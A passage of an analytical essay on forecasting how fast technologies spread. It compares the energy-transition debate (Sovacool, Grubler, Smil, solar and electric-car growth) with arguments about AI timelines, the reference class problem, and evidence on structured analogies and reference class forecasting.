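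Brazil's switch was still quick when measured by all the cars on the road. Flex-fuel cars passed Sovacool's 25% mark in about six years instead of one, which puts Brazil in the middle of his table. But the cars could also run on petrol, so their owners didn't have to use ethanol, and Brazilian ethanol supplied only 18% of the energy used in road transport. A forecaster would have learned little from the 90% figure about how fast Brazil could stop using oil.

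### Why those cases were fast

Grubler and colleagues mainly objected that the ten cases differed from a change of the whole energy system in ways that explained their speed. In most of them, people simply swapped one device or fuel for another without changing anything around it. Denmark could move quickly to plants producing both heat and power because it already had pipes carrying hot water to homes. Other cases were in small countries, or in places that adopted a technology after someone else had spent years making it work.

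To show how much this matters, the critics compared changes in American and Soviet transport. The figures are turnover times, the number of years each change took to go from 10% to 90% of its final level.

| Change | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing steam locomotives | 12 years | 13 years |
| Upgrading railway track | 26 years | 27 years |
| Building the railway network | 54 years | 37 and 44 years (two waves) |
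| Building all transport routes together | 80 years | 80 years |

The resemblance is striking for two countries with such different economies, and it suggests that replacing a component is much faster than building a system. But the evidence covers only one sector in two countries. The bottom row also combines waterways, railways, roads and airways, which people built one after another, so it has to be longer than the time for any one of them.

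The critics also objected that Sovacool started counting too late. The formative phase is the slow early period of experiment before a technology's use takes off. Charlie Wilson, one of the critics, and Nuno Bento found that this phase lasted 22 years on average across 16 energy technologies. They measured it from the first years of continuous commercial sales until 2.5% of potential users had adopted the technology. A count that begins at 1% of the market skips most of this period, and one that begins when a proven product reaches a new country may skip all of it.

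Grubler and colleagues conceded that extreme demand might shorten a technology's formative phase, or early stage, as Sovacool had suggested. Jet aircraft, nuclear power plants and catalytic cracking, a way of refining oil, had relatively short formative phases. All three emerged around the Second World War, when military buyers cared little about price and companies shared their inventions. The atomic bomb is a similar case, and a forecaster who cites it for AGI is assuming comparable demand.

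They made two further points about choosing cases. The first was that Sovacool's list leaves out failures. Indonesia and China changed how their people cooked, but India had seen no comparable change despite running many programmes to bring one about. The second was that fast and slow technologies differ in ways forecasters can measure in advance. In two studies, covering 12 and 22 industrial innovations, turnover times ranged from 2 years, for American brewers adopting the tin can, to 52, for a device British textile firms used in weaving. Installation cost, profitability and industry explained most of this range, so a forecaster who knows these things about a new technology does not need to pick a past technology to compare it with.

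### Sovacool's answer

Sovacool and Geels (2016), in *Further reflections on the temporality of energy transitions*, responded by asking analysts to separate the parts and scales of the energy system, since each can change at its own speed. They also wanted more attention to cases where falling costs or better technology speed up adoption. In slides for an energy conference at the University of Texas, Sovacool (2021) still used his examples of fast change, citing five in devices and many in national energy supply, under a heading that included the phrase "towards acceleration?"

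In *The acceleration of low-carbon transitions* (2025), Sovacool, Geels and 19 colleagues took it as given that several such transitions were speeding up, and asked what was driving them. Grubler and colleagues had ended their reply by hoping researchers would move on from how long transitions take to what it takes to make them fast, so the two sides now largely agree on which question to ask.

### Ten years of solar power

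In November 2016 the British writer Chris Goodall challenged Smil in *The time needed for Energy Transitions*, published by Carbon Commentary. He read Smil's history as implying that a new energy source can grow by at most about 9% a year over the long term. Solar power had grown by an average of about 40% a year for half a century, and Goodall calculated that it would supply half the world's energy in about 16 years if that growth continued. He thought the majority might be right to doubt this, but gave reasons to expect solar to grow faster than coal or oil had. Sunlight is available almost everywhere, and solar panels feed into existing electricity networks, whereas oil needed refineries, filling stations and cars to be built first.

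According to *Global Electricity Review 2026*, an annual survey by the energy think tank Ember, solar panels generated 256 terawatt hours in 2015 and 2,778 in 2025, growing about 27% a year. We can calculate what each assumption would have predicted from the 2015 figure.

| Growth from 2015 | Solar generation in 2025 (terawatt hours) |
|---|---|
| 9% a year, Goodall's reading of Smil | 606 |
| 27% a year, what happened | 2,778 |
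| 40% a year, Goodall's extrapolation | about 7,400 |

The cautious rate was too low by a factor of 4.6. Goodall's fast rate was closer but still too high by a factor of 2.7, so anyone who had planned for it would also have been badly wrong.

Other cautious forecasts of solar power also look poor. Sovacool cites the energy analyst Peter Lund, who estimated in 2010 that solar could supply 15% of the world's electricity in 2050 at the earliest. Solar's share was 8.7% in 2025, based on the world demand of 31,779 terawatt hours given in Argus' *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). It passed 10% in the first half of 2026, according to Sánchez Molina's *Battery boom brings round-the-clock solar closer, Ember says* (2026). Even if solar only added as much each year as it did in 2025, it would reach 15% around 2029.

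Solar has also broken a rule that Grubler and colleagues cited in a footnote. Under this rule, new energy technologies grow about 26% a year until they supply roughly 1% of the world's energy, and then slow down. Solar grew at almost exactly that rate until it passed 1% around 2023, but in 2025 it grew by 30%, its fastest rate in eight years. Two years is a short test, but growth should have been falling by now if the rule held.

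Wind power's growth has been much closer to what the sceptics expected. In the same estimate, Lund projected that wind would not supply more than 25% of electricity before 2050. *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for 'first time ever'* (Lempriere, 2026) reports that wind generation grew by 8.2% in 2025, the same rate as in 2024 and just under the supposed ceiling of 9%. That growth implies a share of about 8.5% in 2025. If wind and total demand keep growing at their 2025 rates, wind will reach 25% around 2046.

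The critics' general approach did better than Smil's forecast. They had said that some technologies could spread fast, especially those that fit into existing systems, and solar panels fit into existing electricity grids. They were also right about the formative phase. Bell Laboratories made its silicon solar cell in 1954, and solar power did not reach about 1% of the world's electricity until around 2015. Under Sovacool's criterion, the transition runs from 1% to 25%. Solar would reach 25% in about 2030 if its share keeps growing as it has, or about 2039 if it only adds as much each year as it did in 2025. A global transition in 15 to 24 years would be remarkably quick, but it would have followed a formative phase of 61 years.

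### Electric cars and everything else

The 2016 dispute produced no forecast of electric car sales that we can check against actual sales. Grubler and colleagues asked readers to compare a Tesla in California, which was expensive and had few places to charge, with the free stoves in Indonesia, and to decide whether a fast transition was likely. Two years later the economist Michael Grubb cited growth of about 30% a year in California's electric car sales as evidence that the transition had reached transport.

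According to Ember's figures, as Lempriere reports them, the world's electric vehicles displaced 1.8 million barrels of oil a day in 2025, and vehicles sold that year accounted for 0.5 million of that. One year's sales raised the total by more than a third, but the whole fleet still displaced less than 2% of the roughly 100 million barrels the world uses each day. As with Brazil's flex-fuel cars, the sales figures support Sovacool's side and the fleet figures support Smil's.

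Smil's view has held up best for the energy system as a whole. *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy* (Evans and Nam, 2026) reports that fossil fuels' share of the world's energy fell from 91% in 1986 to 86.2% in 2025. Wind and solar added more energy in 2025 than any single fossil fuel, but coal, oil and gas also reached record highs. In the Fraser Institute's *Halfway Between Kyoto and 2050*, Smil calculates that fossil fuel consumption rose by 55% between 1997 and 2023. Solar supplied about 1.7% of the world's energy in 2025. Smil counts a transition as starting at 5%, so by his measure solar's has not begun.

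These shares overstate how useful fossil fuels are, because about two-thirds of the energy in the fuels is lost as heat, while nearly all the electricity from a solar panel does useful work. If we credit solar with the fuel that power stations would have burned to produce the same electricity, its share is about 4%. The gap between the two sides is large either way, because electricity is only about 22% of the energy that people finally use. Smil has written that even a greatly accelerated shift would not make fossil fuels a minority source by 2050. On the standard accounting, he would be wrong only if their share fell by 36 percentage points in 25 years, after falling by 5 in the last 39.

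In 2014 Smil acknowledged that a truly cheap way of storing wind and solar power could speed up the energy transition, but he thought pumping water uphill was then the only good large-scale method. Ember reports that battery costs fell 20% in 2024 and 45% in 2025, and that the batteries installed in 2025 could move 14% of that year's new solar generation from midday to other hours. It expects that share to be 34% for 2026.

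## Which past technologies is AI like?

AI forecasters disagree about what kind of thing to compare AI with, whereas both sides in the energy dispute compared solar power with other sources of energy. Forecasters have compared AI with electricity, the internet, the bomber factories of the Second World War and the arrival of a second intelligent species, and the choice of comparison can change a forecast by most of a century.

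### The reference class problem

Suppose a man who smokes and runs regularly wants to know how likely he is to live to 80. In his country, 60% of men reach that age, as do 40% of smokers and 75% of regular runners. All three percentages are correct, but he would get a different estimate from each.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and the standard statement of it is Alan Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007). It arises whenever we can classify a case in several ways and its probability depends on which we choose. For a man who smokes and runs, we could combine the classes and look up the death rate among men who do both. In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, which works well for an insurance company with millions of records. But each extra detail leaves fewer cases to count,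 and the narrowest class contains only the man himself, who is still alive and so provides no death rate.

Hájek thinks part of the problem can be solved, because the man has no single chance of reaching 80, only a chance given that he smokes, a chance given that he runs, and so on, and these do not contradict one another. But the man still needs one number to decide how much to save for his old age. Hájek also argues that people who treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief do not easily escape the problem, because they need some reason to hold one degree of belief instead of another.

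AI is a harder case than the man's lifespan, because the classes are so much smaller and less alike. These are some of the candidates:

| If AI is like… | Time it implies | What the time measures |
|---|---|---|
| American bomber production in wartime | about 3 years | Starting a factory to full output |
| 3G, 4G and the internet | about 5 years | Invention to arrival in a typical country |
| The atomic bomb | nearly 7 years | Discovery of fission to first bomb |
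| AI itself since 2018 | 7 years | First GPT model to solving olympiad mathematics |
| Energy technologies that succeeded | 32 years | Laboratory test to widespread use |
| 31 major technologies | 41 years | Invention to arrival in a typical country |
| Electricity following industrialisation | 50 to 100 years | One transforming technology to the next |
| Famous mathematical conjectures | about 100 years | Statement to even odds of a solution |

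If we count from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the analogy with bomber factories would imply an AI breakthrough in 2025, and the analogy with conjectures would imply one in 2122.

Some of this spread arises because the figures for mobile networks and the 31 technologies measure diffusion rather than invention. But a forecaster who excludes those figures still has to choose between seven years for the atomic bomb and a hundred for the conjectures.

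### The case for electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity because they think AI's effects depend on the slow work that comes after an invention. They describe four stages: researchers find a method, companies turn it into products, early users learn what the products are good for, and organisations and laws adapt. A discussion of these stages published by O'Reilly uses factories as its example. Factories that switched to electricity early gained little, because owners tended to replace one big steam engine with one big electric motor and leave everything else alone. Factories gained much more once owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach half.

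Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence that AI is following the same path comes from hospitals. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, quotes their account of a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. They also listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who is likely to reoffend. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old.

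The 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology distinguishes between having access to a product and using it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

Narayanan, who compares AI with electricity, says in *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". He and Kapoor don't give a more exact figure. When the *AI 2027* team asks them what the world will look like in 2027, they reply that it will look much as it did in 2025, and they don't think a detailed scenario for 2035 or 2045 would mean anything. The 50 to 100 years in the table is what the AI Futures Project calls its guess at their position, based on the gap between industrialisation and electrification.

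### The case against it

The AI Futures Project expects AI systems to start improving AI systems between 2027 and 2035, in a loop that ends with models far more capable than any person. If that happens, the history of electricity is a poor guide, because electric motors did not design better motors. The prediction is an inside view rather than one drawn from a reference class, and the group defends it with separate models of AI progress.

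The group also disputes that AI spreads slowly, even without the loop. It thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, and that the least cautious ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open ChatGPT on their phones today. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year.

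Narayanan and Kapoor see almost no change in how doctors use AI, where others looking at about the same time saw rapid adoption. In the guide to AI as Normal Technology, they cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for jobs like transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Part of the disagreement must come from what the surveys asked and whom. Asking a chatbot for a second opinion also changes a hospital much less than letting software choose the treatment would.

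The group's strongest argument is that the self-improvement loop could start even if hospitals, courts and schools ignored AI completely. Only the companies that build AI would have to use it, and they are lightly regulated, know the technology better than anyone and already use it heavily. The 41-year average is almost no guide to how quickly a few AI companies will adopt their own products.

Narayanan and Kapoor still answer that many obstacles, such as the need to run real experiments, lie outside the AI system. But they acknowledge in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve self-improvement. This concession is important because self-improvement would make electricity the wrong comparison.

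### Bombers and robots

AI that can design things still has to get them built, and *AI 2027* uses the conversion of American industry during the Second World War as a precedent for how fast that could happen. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941 and was finishing about one bomber an hour in 1944. *AI 2027* argues that if human managers could do that, much more capable AI planners could turn car factories into robot factories at least as fast.

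The comparison with Ford's wartime bomber production shows that heavy industry can change within a few years, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly a robot build-up would happen. The B-24 bomber that Ford built had first flown in December 1939, so Ford was copying a machine that worked. The government paid for the planes, and in February 1942 it stopped carmakers from making civilian cars. A robot build-up would go as fast only if there were already a robot worth copying by the million and a buyer as determined as the government was.

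It is also a hand-picked case. In 1942 the same government ordered a giant wooden flying boat from Howard Hughes to carry troops across the Atlantic. It flew once, in 1947, two years after the war ended. Willow Run itself started so slowly that people nicknamed it "Will It Run".

### How the positions have moved in 2026

The two sides now disagree about a narrower set of questions. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson calls whether AI is normal a fundamental question. He accepts that AI is affecting jobs slowly, but thinks its risks are abnormal because even its developers cannot predict what it will be able to do.

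Kapoor and Narayanan answered him later that month in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, named after their essay. They said they had always made separate arguments about jobs and about misuse. Slow adoption by organisations delays the effect on jobs, but it does not protect against attackers, who can cause harm without reorganising a company.

In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reject a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Narayanan and Kapoor see no such bottleneck for AI, and they think freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They therefore expect AI's abilities to reach almost everyone within months and its economic effects to take decades. These views are consistent, but together they rule out electricity as a guide to misuse,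 because access to electricity depended on building power stations, while AI models can be downloaded.

Kapoor and Narayanan have also changed their view of how much AI can do by itself. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from one prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to thousands of lines and that Google had not released the code. But they also said the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. In 2025 they had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform teams of trained people at forecasting world events. That prediction still held in December 2026, but only narrowly, when Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reported a statistical tie between ten professionals and the ten best bots.

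Evidence for the self-improvement loop has grown but is incomplete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. It also says that an AI system able to design its own successor without help does not exist yet and is not inevitable.

### Reference class tennis

Arguments about which past technologies AI is like often become what forecasters call "reference class tennis." One side proposes a class of past cases, the other responds with a different one, and each class supports what the side proposing it already believed.

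Writers disagree about which past technology AI resembles. Critics of *AI 2027* cite electricity, and *AI 2027* cites bomber factories. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a forum essay, compares building human-like AI to meeting another human-like species, which last happened with the Neanderthals. Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* and the later *AI as Social Technology* group language models with markets and bureaucracies, which process information about society and were not introduced on a particular date. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) calls AI far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay may be popular partly because people would like it to be true. But people can also enjoy believing that they live at the turning point of history,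 so motives don't settle which view is right.

The AI Futures Project uses the start of the Covid pandemic to argue against relying on base rates. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the virus. "Growthers" extended the curve of cases and correctly expected a disaster. "Base-raters" thought that very bad outcomes were rare and that the curve would probably bend, even if they couldn't say why.

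Covid is one hand-picked case, and the group admits that someone could cite the comet scare of 1910 as a counterexample. The story is more useful as an example of the reference class problem. Two people could both use base rates and disagree about the danger, because recent outbreaks of new viruses, such as SARS in 2003, gave reason to feel fairly safe, while the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009 did not. By March the virus was spreading in several countries, which was better evidence than either comparison.

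Narayanan and Kapoor sometimes reject historical comparisons, arguing that AI catastrophe has no useful reference class and so estimates of its probability have no real foundation. The AI Futures Project replies that nuclear war has the same problem, although Narayanan and Kapoor treat its risk as better grounded. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. A base rate of one nuclear conflict in 80 years also leaves out current events, such as a leader announcing that he is about to start a nuclear war.

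I think Narayanan and Kapoor are consistent in using history to forecast AI's spread while rejecting it as a guide to AI's dangers, because thousands of organisations have adopted new technologies and none has lost control of a superhuman machine. But the lack of precedent is a reason for a wide range of estimates of those dangers, including some uncomfortably high ones.

In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, proposed a partial remedy, which is to replace the phrase with the name of the method being used. People who have counted cases should say which ones, and people who are extending a trend, comparing AI with one earlier technology or trusting an expert should say so. By this rule, the 41-year average is a reference class, electricity and the bomber factories are analogies, and the prediction of a self-improvement loop is a trend plus a theory about where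 it leads. Naming the method doesn't show who is right, but it stops people from presenting a single case as statistical evidence.

### Two theories of history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) think the people debating AI disagree about much more than AI. They call those who expect AI to change society profoundly "transformationalists" and those who do not "skeptics". They trace the split to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can forecast technology, and whether progress will speed up, hold steady or stagnate.

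The belief that progress keeps accelerating is older than computers. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams noticed how regularly coal output doubled and proposed a "Law of Acceleration". He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s, is the best-known modern defender of this view. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but argues that a steeper curve always replaces it, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks the whole record is the middle of a single S-curve. The data so far cannot easily settle the disagreement, just as the first few years of data on hybrid corn could not have shown where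 its ceiling was.

Modis's own method has produced a forecast that was too low. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%, though he presented this as a rough illustration. About 92% of Americans now use the internet.

Fisher and Severini picture progress as a race between obstacles and the ideas for overcoming them. If obstacles multiply faster, progress stagnates, and if ideas multiply faster, each advance makes the next one easier. They cite a study that found that research productivity, the progress made for a given amount of research, halves about every 13 years. At that rate, the world has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep progress steady.

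If AI made every researcher eight times as productive, it would offset three halvings of research productivity, or 39 years of ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output does not show that this has happened, because engineers can ship more code without having better ideas, and experiments still need time on scarce chips.

Fisher and Severini conclude that the debate cannot be reduced to empirical questions, and that transformationalists carry a heavy burden because they need favourable answers to all three. I think they overstate both points. People can measure, at least roughly, whether AI speeds up research, and the answer would favour one side. A sceptic who is confident that AI won't transform society within 20 years also needs to know how far to trust history. Only someone who gives a wide range of dates avoids most of this burden.

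### AI's own seven years

Reichenbach's advice about narrow classes suggests looking at AI's own past. Two people tried this in an online exchange in October 2025, but it was more complicated than it sounds.

One of them had written that the chance of AGI by 2032 was well below one in a thousand. This writer argued that large language models would not lead to AGI, and that even if somebody soon discovered an approach that could, getting from the first idea to working AGI within seven years was extremely unlikely. The other, a safety researcher, agreed about language models but disagreed about how unlikely the seven-year timeline was.

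The researcher asked readers to imagine a prediction made in 2018, the year OpenAI described its first GPT model, when the best systems could not pass a school science test for 13-year-olds. The prediction is that within seven years, an approach known from a paper or two will attract hundreds of billions of dollars and 40,000 papers, and will produce systems that pass doctoral exams in every field and solve new olympiad problems. The prediction came true, though nearly everyone would have called it absurd in 2018.

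The sceptic answered with longer timelines from AI itself. Backpropagation, the method neural networks use to learn from their errors, dates from 1970, about four decades before AlexNet showed how well it could work. The idea of building intelligence from simple connected units dates from 1943, 73 years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The AI researcher Yann LeCun published a plan for human-level AI in 2022, and said two years later that it would take at least another decade. Even if language models do lead to AGI, seven years had already passed without their producing it, and the 2 to 7 more years that optimists expected would bring the total to 9 to 14.

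The length of each of these timelines depends on where someone chose to start and end it. GPT was the most successful of the many approaches AI researchers were trying in 2018, and its timeline ends short of AGI, so it cannot show that the next approach will probably succeed within seven years. The researcher suggested roughly even odds, based on little more than the fact that some things in AI take less than seven years and others take more.

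But the researcher needed to show only that "extremely unlikely" was too strong, and one case can be substantial evidence of that. Suppose there have been 20 serious approaches to AI and one of them made a leap of this size in seven years. The simplest estimate of the next approach's chance of doing the same is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval that starts at about 0.13%. If there have been 100 approaches, the estimate is 1% and the interval starts at about 0.03%. A probability below 0.1% is just outside the first interval and well below both estimates. Reaching AGI should be less likely than a leap like GPT, but nobody knows how much less.

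The sceptic and the researcher disagreed less than they had thought. The sceptic had never given a probability for the seven-year claim, and the researcher had assumed the one-in-a-thousand figure applied to it. The researcher said that an estimate of "less than 20%" would not have been worth arguing about. Rabi made more progress with Fermi in 1939 because he asked what Fermi meant by "remote".

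The exchange is also out of date. The sceptic wrote that language models had not yet produced a new scientific insight and that mathematicians were using them as a search tool. Within about a year, AI had helped settle several famous open problems. AI's past progress therefore looks faster now than it did to either side, though its history also includes the 1970s and late 1980s, when progress was so disappointing that funding dried up.

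### Which similarities should count

Any two technologies are alike in some way, so a comparison is useful only if the shared features affect speed. The energy researchers found that installation cost, profitability and industry explained most of the difference between fast and slow industrial innovations. Four features seem most relevant to a comparison with AI: how much equipment is already in place, how much else has to change, whether anyone knows how to reach the goal, and how much money people have committed.

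| Case | Equipment in place | What else must change | Known route? | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric factories, 1890s | Little | Buildings and working habits | To the motor, but not to the best layout | Spread over thousands of firms |
| 4G networks, 2009 | Masts | Phones | Yes | Heavy |
| Willow Run, 1941 | Machine tools | Workforce and suppliers | Yes | Government paid |
| Atomic bomb, 1939 | Little | Little outside the project | No | Little until 1942, then enormous |
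| AI tools in AI companies, 2026 | Nearly all | Habits of a few thousand people | Yes | Enormous |
| AI decisions in hospitals, 2026 | Computers | Law, liability and working habits | Partly | Moderate |
| AGI, 2026 | Chips and data centres | Little outside the companies | Disputed | Enormous |

My entries for 2026 are judgements, and other people would fill in some of them differently. But the table shows why no single comparison fits everything people call AI. Software that makes decisions in hospitals looks a lot like electricity in factories. In both cases many people have to change their habits, and there is no quick way to make them do so. AI tools inside AI companies look more like 4G.

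AGI looks most like the atomic bomb, but it is unclear which year of the bomb's history it resembles. Money speeds up a project much more when people know how to reach the goal. President Kennedy set the goal of a moon landing in May 1961, a month after a rocket had carried the first person into orbit, and astronauts landed eight years later. President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in 1971, when some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976. Nobody knew how to find one, and cancer still kills millions of people a year. These two cases are also hand-picked, but they differ in whether people knew how to reach the goal, which is what people arguing about AGI disagree on.

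A forecaster who is unsure about the route to AGI can use more than one class. Suppose AGI is either a research goal that still needs unknown discoveries or an engineering job whose route the companies already know. For the research goal, Davidson's formula, with a first-year chance of 1/300 and 70 years of failure, gives a 2.6% chance of success within ten years. For the engineering job, assume the chance is 90%. The overall forecast is the average of the two, weighted by the probability of each description.

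| Chance that the route is already known | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 29% |
| 50% | 46% |

Doubling the 2.6% base rate would add only one or two percentage points to any of these forecasts, while raising the probability that the route is known from 10% to 30% would add 18. So if the engineering description has even a modest chance of being right, whether the route is known deserves more attention than which slow technologies belong in the base rate.

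Physicists in 1939 had the same uncertainty about the bomb, and they reduced it by counting the neutrons that a splitting nucleus gives off. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a good measurement of how much faster research goes when AI does part of it. Counting lines of code is a poor way to measure this. AI companies could instead give some of their research teams less AI help than others and compare what they discover.

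## Which has forecast better, the fast example or the base rate?

In most controlled tests, forecasters who considered several past cases have done better than those who used one or none. Those tests covered things that happen often, such as strikes, films and road-building. In AI, by contrast, many cautious forecasts since 2021 have been too slow, including some by people with excellent records, and the forecasters who did best mostly extended existing AI trends.

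### One analogy or several

People who forecast by analogy may stop looking as soon as they find a case that suits them. To prevent this, Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to list as many similar cases as they could, rate the similarity of each from 0 to 10, and match its outcome to a possible outcome of the situation they were forecasting. The researchers then always predicted the outcome of the case that the expert had rated most similar.

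The experts forecast eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. The researchers disguised the details of conflicts the experts might have recognised. Each conflict had between three and six possible outcomes, and random guesses would have been right 28% of the time. Experts who forecast however they liked were right 32% of the time, and forecasts made with the procedure were right 46% of the time.

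A longer version of the paper, Green and Armstrong (2004), splits the results by how many analogies each expert could think of.

| Analogies | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 34% |
| One | 53 | 38% |
| Two or more | 44 | 56% |

Having a single analogy improved accuracy by only four percentage points over having none. Nobody assigned the number of analogies at random, so experts who thought of several may simply have known more. But people with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than people with less, so general experience does not explain the difference. The study also covered only eight conflicts, and in the nurses' dispute the unaided experts were right more often, 73% against 57%.

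These results don't favour a pure base rate either. When Green and Armstrong ignored similarity and predicted the outcome that most of the analogies shared, accuracy fell from 46% to 40%. Similarity apparently helps, provided that the expert has looked at more than one case. Experts also did badly when they overruled their own analogies. Only 25% of the 22 forecasts in which they did so were right, whereas the fixed rule would have got 45% right.

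In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami tried a looser version of the method. They asked 55 people with some relevant knowledge to forecast how a disguised European space mission would turn out. Those who used analogies did better than those who relied on unaided judgement, and groups that pooled their analogies did better still. Collaboration had not helped Green and Armstrong's experts, and a single mission is too little evidence to settle whether it helps.

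Investors and film studios seem to rely too heavily on a few familiar cases. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, found that private-equity investors did better with a whole reference class than with a few analogies they already knew. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes an exercise in which a private-equity team worked through an investment step by step and expected a return of about 50%. The team then looked at the most similar investments it could find and saw that its forecast was more than double their returns. The investment was still running, so the comparison shows that the forecast was out of line with the team's own experience, but not that it was wrong.

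The 2012 study also covered film revenues, a part Lovallo describes in McKinsey's podcast *How to take the ‘outside view’*. Volunteers saw only a poster and a short description of a film and rated its similarity to 40 others. Forecasts that combined these ratings with ordinary data, such as the film's budget, had an average error of 25%. A studio head told Lovallo that his studio's forecasts were off by about 100%, and that the studio usually compared a new film with one earlier film and never with more than two. He turned down Lovallo's help because he did not want a record showing that he should have chosen differently.

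People who recommend the outside view also rely on memorable stories. One of McKinsey's is about Kalev Sepp, a former American special-forces officer who collected 53 past counterinsurgency campaigns in 2004 to guide strategy in Iraq. He took little more than 36 hours according to the article, but in the podcast Lovallo first says 72 hours and later 48.

The best-known story, retold by Green and Armstrong, comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who named the outside view with Lovallo. Kahneman was designing a school course in Israel with a small team, whose members predicted it would take 18 to 30 months. He then asked one of them, who had long experience of such projects, how similar teams had done. The man recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The man had known the other teams' record when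 he made his own forecast, but he had not thought to use it.

### Budgets for roads and railways

Bent Flyvbjerg turned Kahneman's idea into a working method for large projects. In reference class forecasting, planners collect similar finished projects, work out how far each went over budget, and raise the new budget enough to give the chance they want of staying within it. For example, if half of all similar roads cost at least 15% more than planned, a planner who wants an even chance of staying within budget adds 15%. In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg writes that the method should correct both honest optimism and strategic misrepresentation, in which planners understate costs to win approval.

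Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared 39 British transport projects approved since then with 68 American ones, whose planners had estimated costs by computer simulation.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying within budget that planners aimed for | 50% | 70% |
| Projects that stayed within budget | 62% | 53% |
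| Average overrun | 5% | 8% |

Before 2003, large British public projects cost an average of 38% more than planned. The fall to 5% somewhat overstates the method's effect, because the earlier figure covers 50 public projects of many kinds, while the later one covers only transport. Park also left out cancelled projects, which probably include some of the worst. The American comparison is better evidence, because planners in the United States allowed more room for error and still went over budget more often.

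Individual British projects remained very unpredictable. One cost 58% less than its estimate and another 176% more. The base rate removed most of the bias from the average, but planners still couldn't tell which project would go wrong. The correction is very useful to a government that builds dozens of roads, but much less useful to someone forecasting a single event.

Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, compared forecasting methods on data from real projects and found that reference class forecasting predicted both cost and time better than the usual alternatives. Themsen (2019), in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, studied Denmark's programme to replace all its railway signals, whose planners used reference class forecasting to set a budget of 23.6 billion kroner.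 By 2017 the managers expected to spend the entire reserve of 4.3 billion, finish at least nine years late and deliver less than they had promised. Themsen concludes that the method does not produce more accurate estimates. One failure cannot support that conclusion, because a planner who accepts a 50% chance of overspending should expect to overspend half the time, although the nine-year delay is harder to explain this way.

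### Technology forecasts scored as a set

Technology forecasters rarely have dozens of similar finished projects to consult. The fairest way to judge them is to score every forecast on a list written in advance, including the dull ones.

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel of judges score the list in 2002. The judges thought fewer than half of the forecasts had come true in time, but about 80% of those on computers and communications had.

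A later reviewer chose professional futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones to avoid hand-picking them. Many of their predictions were too vague or too distant to grade. Among those the reviewer could grade, the physicist Michio Kaku was right 3% of the time, Ray Kurzweil 7% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Kurzweil's admirers often say he is right 86% of the time. The reviewer graded the list behind that claim and still got 7%, so a futurist's score depends heavily on who grades it.

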